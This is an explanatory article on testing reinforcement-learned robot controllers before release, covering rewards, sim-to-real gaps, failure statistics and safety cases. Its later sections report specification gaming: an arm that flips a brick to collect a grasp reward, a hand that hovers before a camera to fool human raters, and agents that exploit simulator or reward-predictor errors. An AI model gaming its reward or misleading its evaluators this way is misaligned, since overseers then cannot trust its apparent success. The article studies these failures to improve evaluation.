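# Analysing Reinforcement-Learned Robot Controllers Before Deployment

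## Why learned robot controllers are studied before deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score of its results. Roboticists use it to produce controllers, the functions that turn what a robot senses into what its motors do next. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand from the equations of the robot's motion. With reinforcement learning, they write a scoring rule and a simulation of the robot, and an optimisation procedure produces the controller, which is usually a neural network and has no readable source code. Some robots on sale already use learned controllers to walk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) lists three makers of four-legged robots that report using learned control, for work such as industrial inspection, delivery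 and rescue.

Nobody has written down what a learned controller will do, so analysts have to find out by running it many times, disturbing it, searching for inputs that make it fail, or examining the network's internals. Robots suit this work because analysts can check predictions made in simulation on a physical machine.

### From a reward to a gait

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained it to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Its controller receives an observation of about 150 numbers fifty times a second: the velocity of the body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, the controller's last output, and 108 measurements of the ground around the robot. The controller returns an action, here a target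 position for each joint, which a simple feedback rule converts into motor torque.

A policy, also called a controller here, is a function that maps observations to actions. A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. In ANYmal's training, a rollout ended when the robot's body hit something or after 20 seconds. The policy runs in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the policy's next observation, so a small error at one step alters the input to every later step.

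The reward is the number that training tries to maximise, and it stands in for what the designer wants. ANYmal's reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. Two pay the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and one pays for longer steps. The other six subtract for bouncing, for tipping, for violent joint motion, for torque, for abrupt changes of target, and for collisions of the knees, shanks or feet. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward,

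$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the expectation averages over everything random in the rollouts, and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rudin and colleagues used 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second ahead then counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for about 8 per cent.

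ANYmal's controller was trained with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most work on walking robots. In each round, the current policy is held constant while it collects a batch of 24 time steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that turned out better than a second network, the critic, had forecast become more likely and the rest less likely. It also clips each adjustment, so that once an action has become about 20 per cent more or less likely than it was under the old policy, pushing further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. This keeps one unlucky batch from ruining the policy. Researchers like PPO because it is simple and easy to spread over many processors, according to *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023). ANYmal needed 1,500 rounds,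 which took under 20 minutes on one graphics card.

All of this happened in a simulator, a program that computes a robot's next state from its current state and an action. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define a simulator as a function that produces each next state with the same probability as the real environment, but no physics engine does this exactly. The remaining difference between a policy's behaviour in the simulator and on the physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, quantify this gap for Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, by measuring the difference between hardware and simulator data.

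Designers usually use domain randomisation to help a policy tolerate the differences between simulation and hardware. They vary the simulator's physics, noise and disturbances during training. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated ANYmal robot its own ground friction, drawn between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed the robots every ten seconds, changing their speed by up to a metre per second.

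A robot cannot determine some properties, such as friction, from its sensor readings at a single instant, though it may be able to infer them from the last few time steps. Some policies are therefore recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. These policies can respond to identical observations with different actions, so an analyst who wants to replay a decision has to restore the hidden state as well as the robot's pose.

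None of the nine reward terms used to train the ANYmal robot prescribes a gait, but the trained policies always learned to trot. Many also dragged a leg or carried the body unreasonably high or low. Rudin and colleagues adjusted the reward weights until they had a policy suitable for the robot, which they could do because faults like a dragging leg are easy to see.

### The decision to release

"Before deployment" means the point after training when the network's weights no longer change and someone must decide whether the policy may run on robots that work near people or expensive equipment. Tang and colleagues grade how close published work is to full deployment, from level 0 (simulation only) through laboratory tests and real operating conditions to level 5 (a commercial product). ANYmal's policy ran with fixed weights and sent its outputs directly to the joint motors' own feedback rule,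 without a filter or a constraint check, so whatever the network had learned directly affected how the legs moved.

Analysis before deployment differs from runtime monitoring, in which a second system checks the robot while it works and raises an alarm. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, argues for both because no set of tests covers every situation.

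The evidence closest to hand is the average reward, and it is weak evidence. A weighted sum lets a policy make up for one thing with another. In the weights that Rudin and colleagues published, a knee knocking against a step costs a thousandth of what perfect speed tracking earns in the same instant. A policy that knocked its knees on every stair could therefore score almost as well as one that never did. Zolfagharian separates reward faults, where an agent falls short of the desired reward, from functional faults, where it enters an unsafe state, and points out that the two are often in tension: a car that ignores a stop sign arrives sooner and may score higher. (Specification gaming, where a policy earns the reward in a way the designer never intended, is the extreme case.)

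A success rate measures what the designer cares about, but it is an average over the conditions the tester chose, and it can completely hide conditions in which the controller performs badly. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a simulated room in which an agent has to reach a reward. The agent collected the reward in about 97 per cent of runs when the reward was in the southern part of the room, as in training, but in only 23 per cent when the reward was in the north.

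Rare failures are even harder to find. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who drew starting poses at random would probably have run tens of thousands of episodes without seeing a fall. The researchers then trained a predictor on failures from earlier in the same training, when the humanoids fell more often, and used it to pick the starting poses most likely to cause a fall. With this method, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. The falls were concentrated in certain starting poses, and a robot that often starts from one of them would fall more often than the average rate.

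Companies that ship learned controllers look beyond average performance. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes the release of a learned policy for Spot that works together with an older, hand-designed controller. Training produced a policy that did better on average across the simulated terrains. The engineers then tested it in benchmark scenarios of rising difficulty, such as increasingly slippery floors, and checked that it improved on the cases they had targeted without getting worse in hundreds of others. After that, it went to an internal fleet that runs for more than 2,000 hours a week, and only then to customers. Falls that the engineers could reproduce in simulation were added to the training or test set. This procedure mostly finds failures that happen to occur in the scenarios or the fleet. The older controller already went hundreds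 of hours between falls, so a week of fleet time may yield ten falls or fewer.

A firm could also write its decision down as a rule. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a preprint from a company in Seoul, proposes five thresholds that a robot arm's policy must meet before deployment. They include a grasp success rate of at least 92 per cent, no more than 3 per cent of objects dropped, and no collisions. The numbers are one company's choice, but requiring a policy to meet every threshold is still better than using a single score, because high speed cannot make up for a collision.

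### What robots offer an analyst

Much of the early work on analysing learned agents used grid worlds, small boards on which an agent steps from square to square. The best-known experiment in the study by Déletang and colleagues shows both the value and the limits of such work. An agent walks up a T-shaped maze to find a pill at one end of the crossbar. Agent A trained only in mazes where a sand floor meant that the pill was on the left and a grass floor meant that it was on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In the mazes familiar to A, both agents went to the correct end almost every time, so watching them there would not have told them apart. The researchers then placed the pill at random, independently of the floor. When the pill was on the left, B went left with probability 0.996, but A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because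 it had learned to follow the floor.

The logic of that experiment also applies to robots. An analyst changes one factor, holds the others constant and sees whether the behaviour changes. In a robot simulator, the factor might be friction, the mass of a load or a push from the side, all of which are easy to change. The analyst can also rewind a rollout to the moment before a fall and rerun it from there with one factor changed.

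Researchers can also run many trials quickly in simulation. Kim ran 30,000 simulated grasping episodes in under 14 hours on a single workstation, though with a scripted controller instead of a learned one. On hardware, a failed attempt can damage the robot (*CalVLA*, 2026).

A grid-world agent exists only in its simulator, so an explanation of its behaviour can be tested only there. A robot's simulator is a model that may be wrong, and tests on the real robot provide a second, independent result. In simulation, for example, the policy for the ANYmal robot climbed 20-centimetre steps, about the limit of what its legs can reach, with nearly 100 per cent success. On the real robot, the policy was less robust, mostly at high speed, because the ground map built from laser scans was much less accurate than the simulated one. Rudin and colleagues lowered the top commanded speed from the 0.75 metres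 per second of their simulated tests to 0.6. An analysis confined to the simulator would have overestimated how well the robot climbed stairs.

Predictions can also hold up when checked against real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a learned model that generates video of the results of a robot's actions, from which GPT-5 judges whether the task succeeded. Across six general-purpose manipulation policies, with 90 matched sessions each, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. This is impressive for ranking policies, but the correlation is based on only six points. The model also received each policy's actions as input, so it predicted the effects of those actions, not which actions the policy would choose.

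Such comparisons are possible because whether a robot succeeded is mostly a physical fact. ANYmal succeeded if it crossed the terrain without its body touching anything. Uesato and colleagues counted a fall when the humanoid's head dropped below a set height. For manipulation, where success is more open to argument, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) endorses a protocol in which evaluators write down the criteria before the run and someone else scores it.

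A walking policy is also often small enough to study in detail, with only a few hundred thousand weights. An analyst can record every unit of such a network during a rollout, and for some small controllers can even check mathematically whether any permitted input causes a violation. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions, are much larger. GR00T N1.6, one of the VLAs Kim tested, has three billion parameters.

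### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to using robots as a testbed is that the findings may apply only to robots. Walking policies act over short timescales. ANYmal's policy trained on 20-second rollouts, with a discount that gave almost no weight to rewards five seconds away. It took no instructions in words and did not plan over hours. An analyst who discovers how it balances may learn very little about a software agent that reads documents and works on a task for a day.

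Even within robotics, a pattern of failure in walking robots trained on a reward need not appear in robot arms trained on human demonstrations. Tang and colleagues list long, open-ended tasks among the problems that reinforcement learning on robots has yet to solve. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, observes that the most compelling results in general-purpose manipulation have come from imitating human demonstrations.

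This objection is right about findings, and the usual reply accepts that but holds that methods may still transfer. Some small-scale evidence supports this. Uesato and colleagues used the same search on a simulated racing car, where failure means hitting a wall rather than losing balance, and it found failures in 198 times fewer episodes than random testing. The method assumes that early versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final one, and the researchers say it will not work where this is false. Déletang and colleagues go further and claim that their procedure applies to language models such as GPT-3. However, all six of their worked cases are grid worlds, and they expect the hard part with language models to be finding the right hypotheses and interventions.

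To show that a method transfers, researchers have to apply it to a different kind of agent, record its predictions in advance, and find that they come true more often than predictions from ordinary testing. It helps if the new agent has a planted flaw, like agent A's reliance on the floor, because the researchers then know what the method should find. Showing that a finding transfers requires repeating the same measurement on the other agents, in several independently trained networks of each kind, because a quirk of one network may result only from its random starting weights.

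Two agents can perform equally well on a task but solve it in different ways, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. Déletang and colleagues built a maze in which the floor at the entrance showed which way to turn at the far end. Two agents solved it almost perfectly, one with a recurrent network and one with no internal memory. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall midway through the maze. When the cue pointed left, the recurrent agent still turned left with probability 0.996, but the agent without memory did so with probability only 0.107. It had been using its position to keep track of the cue, by walking along the wall on the side where it would have to turn.

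## Why a learned policy is hard to predict on a physical robot

Since 2015, researchers have compared reinforcement learning algorithms on the Gymnasium Ant, a simulated body with four legs. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical version for researchers who have never worked with a robot. It weighs 1.2 kilograms and has a round body 15 centimetres across, with two motors in each leg. Most of the structure is 3D-printed, and the other parts cost about $2,200. Cables connect the robot to mains power and to the computer that runs the policy.

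The policy receives 24 numbers: the angles and speeds of the eight joints, the rotation and acceleration of the body, and the direction in which the robot should walk. It returns a target position for each joint. An overhead camera tracks the robot, and the reward at each step is the distance covered in the required direction,

$$r_t = (\mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_{t-1}) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the robot's position and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is a vector of length 1 pointing the required way. When the robot leaves a circle 30 centimetres in radius, the direction flips, so it walks back and forth without anyone carrying it to the start. ANYmal's reward had six penalty terms for rough or clumsy motion. The Ant's reward has none.

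Lupu and colleagues trained some policies on the robot itself, running five 80-minute trials with each of two algorithms. The simpler algorithm produced a slow walk of 2 to 4 centimetres a second within about an hour. They also trained several thousand policies in simulation (the paper says 2,304 in one place and 6,912 in another), without domain randomisation. They picked about ten of these, with simulated speeds spaced evenly from 13 to 23 centimetres a second, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All of them walked in the right direction, but the fastest policy in simulation came sixth on hardware, so a developer who chose by simulated score would have missed five better policies. Some of the change in ranking may be chance, since ten minutes is a short test.

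### Simulator errors that training exploits

In earlier experiments with the same robot, the simulated ant learned to jitter its feet, with its motors switching rapidly between extremes. This moved it forward fast enough to earn a high reward, but the same motion did not move the real robot forward.

The simulated ant earned its reward by making plenty of forward progress, which is what the researchers wanted, so the reward was not at fault. The error was in the simulated physics, most likely in the contact between foot and floor. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off within one step. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that simulators replace all this with something that takes less computation, such as a stiff spring and a damper at a single point. An ordinary gait makes a few contacts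 a second, so a slightly wrong push at each one hardly matters. A jittering foot presumably gets that wrong push many more times.

To fix this, Lupu and colleagues sent rapid motor commands to the simulated robot and adjusted the softness and damping of its contacts until the robot stopped sliding. They also made the simulated motors respond more slowly. The fix was sensible, but they knew to run this test only because they had already seen the exploit.

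Training tends to find such errors even when the simulator is right on average. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the effect simulation optimisation bias. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights, $J(\theta)$ for its true expected discounted reward, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ for its average across $n$ simulators with randomly drawn physical properties. Then

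$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \geq 0.$$

Choosing the policy with the best simulated score favours policies whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose that ten policies all walk at 15 centimetres a second in reality, and that the simulator misjudges each by 2 centimetres a second, up or down with equal odds. The errors average out to zero, but the best simulated speed will be 17 centimetres a second in all but about one case in a thousand, and the chosen policy will still walk at 15. With more policies to choose from and larger possible errors, the gap between simulated and real performance grows.

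Domain randomisation reduces this bias because a policy that has to do well in many simulators at once can gain less from the quirks of any one. Muratore and colleagues estimate how far a policy has overfitted to its training simulators, and stop training when the estimate is low enough. Their controllers for balancing a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart worked on laboratory hardware without further training. The proof assumes, however, that the real machine's properties come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If every simulator uses the same faulty model of contact, varying the friction between them does not correct it.

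The sim-to-real gap therefore depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap for a policy $\pi$ as $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, which can be small for one policy and large for another in the same simulator. A simulator that predicts a trotting gait well may predict a jittering one badly. If a team retrains a policy that transferred well to hardware, that success is only weak evidence that the new policy will transfer too.

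### Late and noisy signals

A policy can also fail when the simulator models the robot's body correctly, because the policy's information is old or its commands arrive late. In many simulators, a motor delivers the requested torque instantly. A real motor takes time to build up torque, its gears have play, and the manufacturer's software may filter or cap the command. The motors on a cheaper version of the Ant, which costs about $500, respond one time step late, and the simulator left out this delay.

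A delay of one step can stop a controller from steadying a robot. Let $x_t$ be how far the robot leans from upright, and suppose the controller corrects the whole lean at each step, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t - x_t = 0$. Without delay, the robot is upright one step after any push. If the correction uses the previous reading instead, then $x_{t+1} = x_t - x_{t-1}$. After a push of size 1, the lean cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. If the controller corrected 20 per cent more strongly, the robot would still settle quickly without the delay, but with the delay its swings would grow until it fell.

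The delay may not be constant. On the Ant, the time between a command and the next sensor reading depends on how long the computer takes to choose an action, and Lupu and colleagues saw learning performance vary with the computer they used.

Many simulators model sensor noise by adding an independent random error of fixed average size to each reading. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real errors depend on temperature, motion, lighting and surface, and persist from one reading to the next. A policy with a memory can average out errors that change at random fifty times a second, but not an error that stays the same for several seconds.

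Engineers can look for these faults separately. To find errors in the simulated physics, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the robot and comparing their responses. For sensors, it recommends comparing readings taken in matched states and measuring the total delay. However, replaying fixed commands leaves out the policy's reactions, so a small mismatch in the replay may become large once the policy responds to it.

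### Small errors in a closed loop

How large it becomes depends on whether the loop of robot and policy shrinks errors or magnifies them. Suppose that each step adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $a$. After $T$ steps, the total is

$$e_T = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^T - 1}{a - 1}.$$

At fifty steps a second, two seconds is 100 steps. If $a$ is 0.98, the error after two seconds is about 43 times $\varepsilon$, and it never exceeds 50 times. If $a$ is 1.02, the error is 312 times $\varepsilon$ and still growing. The two systems look almost identical over a single step. Learned controllers can work on hardware because a good one corrects a lean before it becomes a fall, which keeps $a$ below 1 most of the time. A slip or a missed foothold can push $a$ above 1 for a moment, and the robot may not recover.

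In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured how prediction errors grow in a simulator that is itself a neural network. The network predicts the next state of an ANYmal robot from its recent states and commands, then uses its own predictions as input for later steps. Versions trained to predict one step ahead were better at one step than versions trained on their own eight-step rollouts, but their errors were 2.6 times as large after two seconds. Deleting the smallest 30 per cent of a network's weights also did more harm over the longer horizon. The trimmed network kept 90 per cent of its skill at one step and 39 per cent at two seconds.

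Singh then trained policies inside such simulators and ran them in a separate physics model. Singh briefly retrained eighteen copies of the published network on data from that physics model, and all of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original at both one step and eight. But thirteen of them produced policies that failed, so accuracy over a fraction of a second was a poor guide to whether a policy would walk. The evidence is limited because Singh worked alone, built the physics model by hand, studied one gait on flat ground and tested nothing on a real robot.

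### Hardware that wears and breaks

A simulated robot starts every rollout as good as new, but the physical Open Ant wore holes in its feet while learning to walk. Lupu and colleagues had to print rubbery socks to protect the feet. The robot's steps also ground dust from the wooden floor, and the dust built up and changed the friction under its feet.

Other parts changed less visibly. A power connector appeared to lose contact when the robot vibrated, and the brief drops in voltage interrupted communication with the motors. The cheaper version's knee motors can overheat because they need about 0.54 newton metres of torque to carry the robot but can sustain only 0.28. In a test with a heavy load, one of them reached 72 °C after about half an hour and shut down. On robots that carry a battery, falling voltage also reduces the torque available to the joints, an effect that simulators rarely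 include, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. A five-minute test at the start of the day would miss most of these problems.

Some failures end the experiment. A leg of the Ant broke during one of the learning trials, possibly because a screw was missing. The researchers repaired it within ten minutes, but they had designed the robot for that, with printed parts, oversized motors and joint limits that stop the legs from hitting each other. They also cut the initial period of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly to protect the hardware. Larger robots are harder to repair and can hurt people. Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy exploiting simulator errors may damage the robot, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that it may also harm people nearby.

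Analysts have the least physical evidence about the failures that matter most, because people are unwilling to run the tests that would provide it, such as pushing a heavy robot down a staircase a thousand times to measure how often it falls.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a robot completes $n$ trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

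$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

At ten minutes each, the length of the Ant's hardware tests, 30,000 trials would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous walking. Robotics laboratories work on a very different scale. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, say that most studies report 20 to 40 physical trials of a policy. Twenty clean trials leave room for a failure rate of 14 per cent, and forty for one of 7 per cent. (Deliberate searches can uncover rare failures in far fewer runs.)

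The bound also depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the trials are independent. A thousand trials on one robot, with one set of feet on one floor, share whatever is unusual about that robot and floor, so they provide less information than a thousand trials on different machines.

The other assumption is that the trials are drawn from the conditions of deployment. This is usually false because testers choose conditions they can set up. A walking robot might complete 1,000 trials on dry floors without falling. If it then spends 2 per cent of its working life on wet floors, where it falls half the time, its overall failure rate is at least 1 per cent, more than three times the calculated bound. The bound is correct for dry floors, but no number of further trials on them would reveal the problem.

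Test conditions can change even when testers try to keep them constant. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested robot arms that had learned to fold a shirt from human demonstrations. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from a set of four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same arrangements. If its success rate had still been 65 per cent, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. The researchers noticed the change because they had recorded the starting arrangements and could reproduce them. The difference between the laboratory and a customer's building will be larger than the change caused by this reorganisation.

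### Good practice in physical trials

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend several habits that make a small number of trials more informative. One is to define success in detail before the first run. They saw the need for this when three of them disagreed about a run in which a robot poured ice into a sink, paused, and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

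When comparing policies, testers should match the starting conditions, for instance by laying a saved photograph over the live camera image. They should alternate between the policies in a single session, without letting the evaluator know which one is running. This stops changes in lighting or the evaluator's preference from favouring one policy.

Reports should include the number of runs as well as the percentage. In a pancake-flipping task, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83 per cent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 per cent), but the researchers calculated an 11 per cent probability that the second policy was the better one. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, that probability would have been close to zero.

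They also ask evaluators to score each stage of a task and describe the failures. A third pancake policy succeeded in only 17 per cent of runs, but it flipped the pancake every time and usually failed while trying to pick the pancake up afterwards. In another task, two policies placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When one failed, it had mostly lost its grip on the bar, while the other picked the bar up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. An engineer would repair these two policies differently, and a buyer might strongly prefer one of them.

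All of this makes comparisons between policies fairer and failures easier to understand, but it does not tighten the 3/n bound, which depends only on the number of trials.

### What a safety case can rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that such a case must rely on offline evaluation, because testing safety in the real world is slow, expensive and itself unsafe. They are writing about robots that carry out many tasks from written instructions, but their reasoning applies equally to a walking controller. They count written tests of a robot's judgement and a limited number of controlled hardware trials as offline evaluation, as well as simulation.

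The 3/n bound supports their argument. Kim ran enough simulated grasping episodes in less than a day to test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, far more episodes than physical testing can provide.

Those episodes bound the failure rate only in the simulator. A policy that has learned to exploit an error in the simulator will pass every test that contains the same error. The jittering ant could have completed 30,000 clean runs in the simulator that produced it, and those runs would still not have measured its failure rate on a physical robot. Generated video can replace the physics engine, but it introduces its own errors.

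Badithela and colleagues offer a partial answer. They run a policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a small random sample of those scenes on a real robot. In its simplest form, their estimate of real performance is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the simulated score in scene $i$, $Y_i$ is the real score, $N$ is the number of scenes run only in simulation, and $n$ is the number run in both. The first term is the simulator's verdict, and the second corrects it by the average error in the paired trials. A simulator that is too generous by 10 points will, on average, have those 10 points taken off again.

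They tried the method on an arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them down elsewhere. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90 per cent confidence interval for one policy's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. An interval that narrow would have taken roughly 80 trials on hardware alone, so the simulations replaced about a quarter of the physical trials. The correlation between scores in simulation and reality was 0.72 for this policy. For a second policy, tested from three easy starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations did not help.

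The saving is useful but modest, and the method still assumes that the scenes are drawn from deployment conditions. It also estimates an average score, which is unsuitable for assessing rare failures. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, 60 paired trials have a 0.6 per cent chance of including a failure, so the correction will almost never reflect failures that the simulator does not reproduce.

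Developers can test a policy in a simulator other than the one it was trained in, as Singh did, because an exploit that depends on one simulator's errors is less likely to work in another. They can also test learned simulators by taking a policy already known to walk and running it in each one. In one of Singh's secondary analyses, this was a good way to rank the simulators by the quality of the policies they would produce. Neither check would expose an error that all the simulators share.

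Sinha and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list the sim-to-real gap as an open problem, call for statistically sound ways to combine simulated and real tests, and want evaluation to continue after release. They argue convincingly that offline evaluation is what developers can afford, but that does not make the simulated evidence more accurate. A developer can check for a failure rate of a few per cent without relying on the simulator, because 100 physical trials with no failures bring the upper bound down to 3 per cent. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer has to rely almost entirely on the simulator, and few laboratories could afford the physical trials needed to show whether that reliance is justified.

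## Robot arms that earned reward without doing the task

A policy trained in a perfectly accurate simulator can still be useless, because training optimises for reward and the reward may be wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of about 60 examples of agents that satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose. The jittering Open Ant relied on an error in the simulated physics to earn its reward, but the two best-known cases in manipulation, a simulated arm and a simulated hand, required only a mistake in how their designers measured success.

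### The flipped brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated arm trained to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy set the speed of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers, and received the position and orientation of both bricks. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

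The obvious reward is 1 for every step at which one brick sits on the other, and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing from that reward alone, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers therefore added shaping rewards, which are given for progress towards the goal.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
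| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on the second | 1 |
| Approaching the first brick | Rises as the fingertips get closer | 0 to 0.125 |
| Approaching the second brick | Rises as the grasped brick nears the stacking position | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The reward for a later stage replaces the rewards for earlier ones, so a step with the bricks stacked earns a total reward of 1. Only the version with all five terms solved the whole task from the ordinary starting positions.

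The grasp term relies on the paper's stated assumption that a brick at that height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While the researchers were designing these terms, the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. They blamed a calculation that used the wrong reference point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. For example, flipping a brick 5 centimetres tall would raise its bottom face from table level to 5 centimetres above the table, and the arm would collect 0.25 at every remaining step without holding anything.

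Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent earned reward "for the height of the bottom face", which sounds as if the reward increased with height. The table in the original paper shows a fixed bonus for any height above a threshold. This helps to explain why the arm stopped at flipping the brick, which was easier than lifting it and earned the same bonus. If the reward had been proportional to height, lifting the brick to 30 centimetres would have earned six times as much as turning it over, and training would have favoured lifting.

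Flipping the brick earned less than stacking it reliably, assuming that the faulty version used the rewards in the table. An arm that flips the brick in the first second collects 0.25 for 130 steps, or 32.5. Even if the flipped brick also counted as grasped for the last term, the arm could earn at most 0.5 a step, or 75 in an episode. Policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. But a learner that has never completed a stack has not experienced the larger reward, and it risks losing the bonus if it tries anything else with the brick. Popov and colleagues report a similar trap in which the arm did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. In another failure, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking.

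Choosing a better reference point is difficult. If the reward used the brick's centre, the arm could stand a 7-centimetre-long brick on its end, with its centre at 3.5 centimetres, and earn the bonus. The lowest corner would be safer, since it is at height 0 for any brick resting on the table, but a brick lying crookedly on top of the other one would still count as grasped. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the finished stack, in which the brick's top face is above its bottom face and its bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick.

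Popov and colleagues also trained agents without shaping rewards by starting episodes at random points along the successful runs of a controller that could already do the task. Many episodes then began close to a finished stack, so the plain reward of 1 was enough. All the agents in this experiment learned the task within a million steps. This method removes the grasp term and its loophole, but it requires a person or a controller that can already do at least part of the task.

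### The hand in front of the camera

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a neural network to predict reward from people's judgements. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The network, called the reward predictor, learns to agree with these choices, and the policy trains on the predicted reward. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the predictor's probability that the person chooses the first clip is

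$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If people choose the first clip nine times out of ten, the best fit has $R_1 - R_2 = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If they choose each clip half the time, the best fit gives both the same reward. (The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, which changes the numbers slightly.)

The method works well on some tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

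In the same project, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object while people watched through a single camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine learning results, quotes OpenAI's account of the case.

The equation shows how the predictor could learn to reward this. From that camera, a hand in front of the object looks nearly the same as a hand around it, so people cannot choose between the two but prefer either one to a hand far away. The predictor then gives hovering about the same reward as grasping. Hovering is much easier, so the policy is likely to learn it first. The next clips show more hovering, people judge it better than the alternatives, and the predicted reward stays high. The predictor might have been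 able to distinguish the two positions from the robot's joint angles, but the judgements did not train it to do so.

More judgements from the same camera would have reinforced the predictor's error, so OpenAI added visual cues that helped people judge depth. A different failure in the same work did require more judgements. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a policy for the video game Pong that hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. People had stopped giving feedback early in training, and the predictor overestimated the reward for situations that nobody had judged. An analyst who finds an exploit of a learned reward should therefore check whether people ever judged the behaviour. If people approved of it, they need a better view or better instructions.

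### When a reward is hackable

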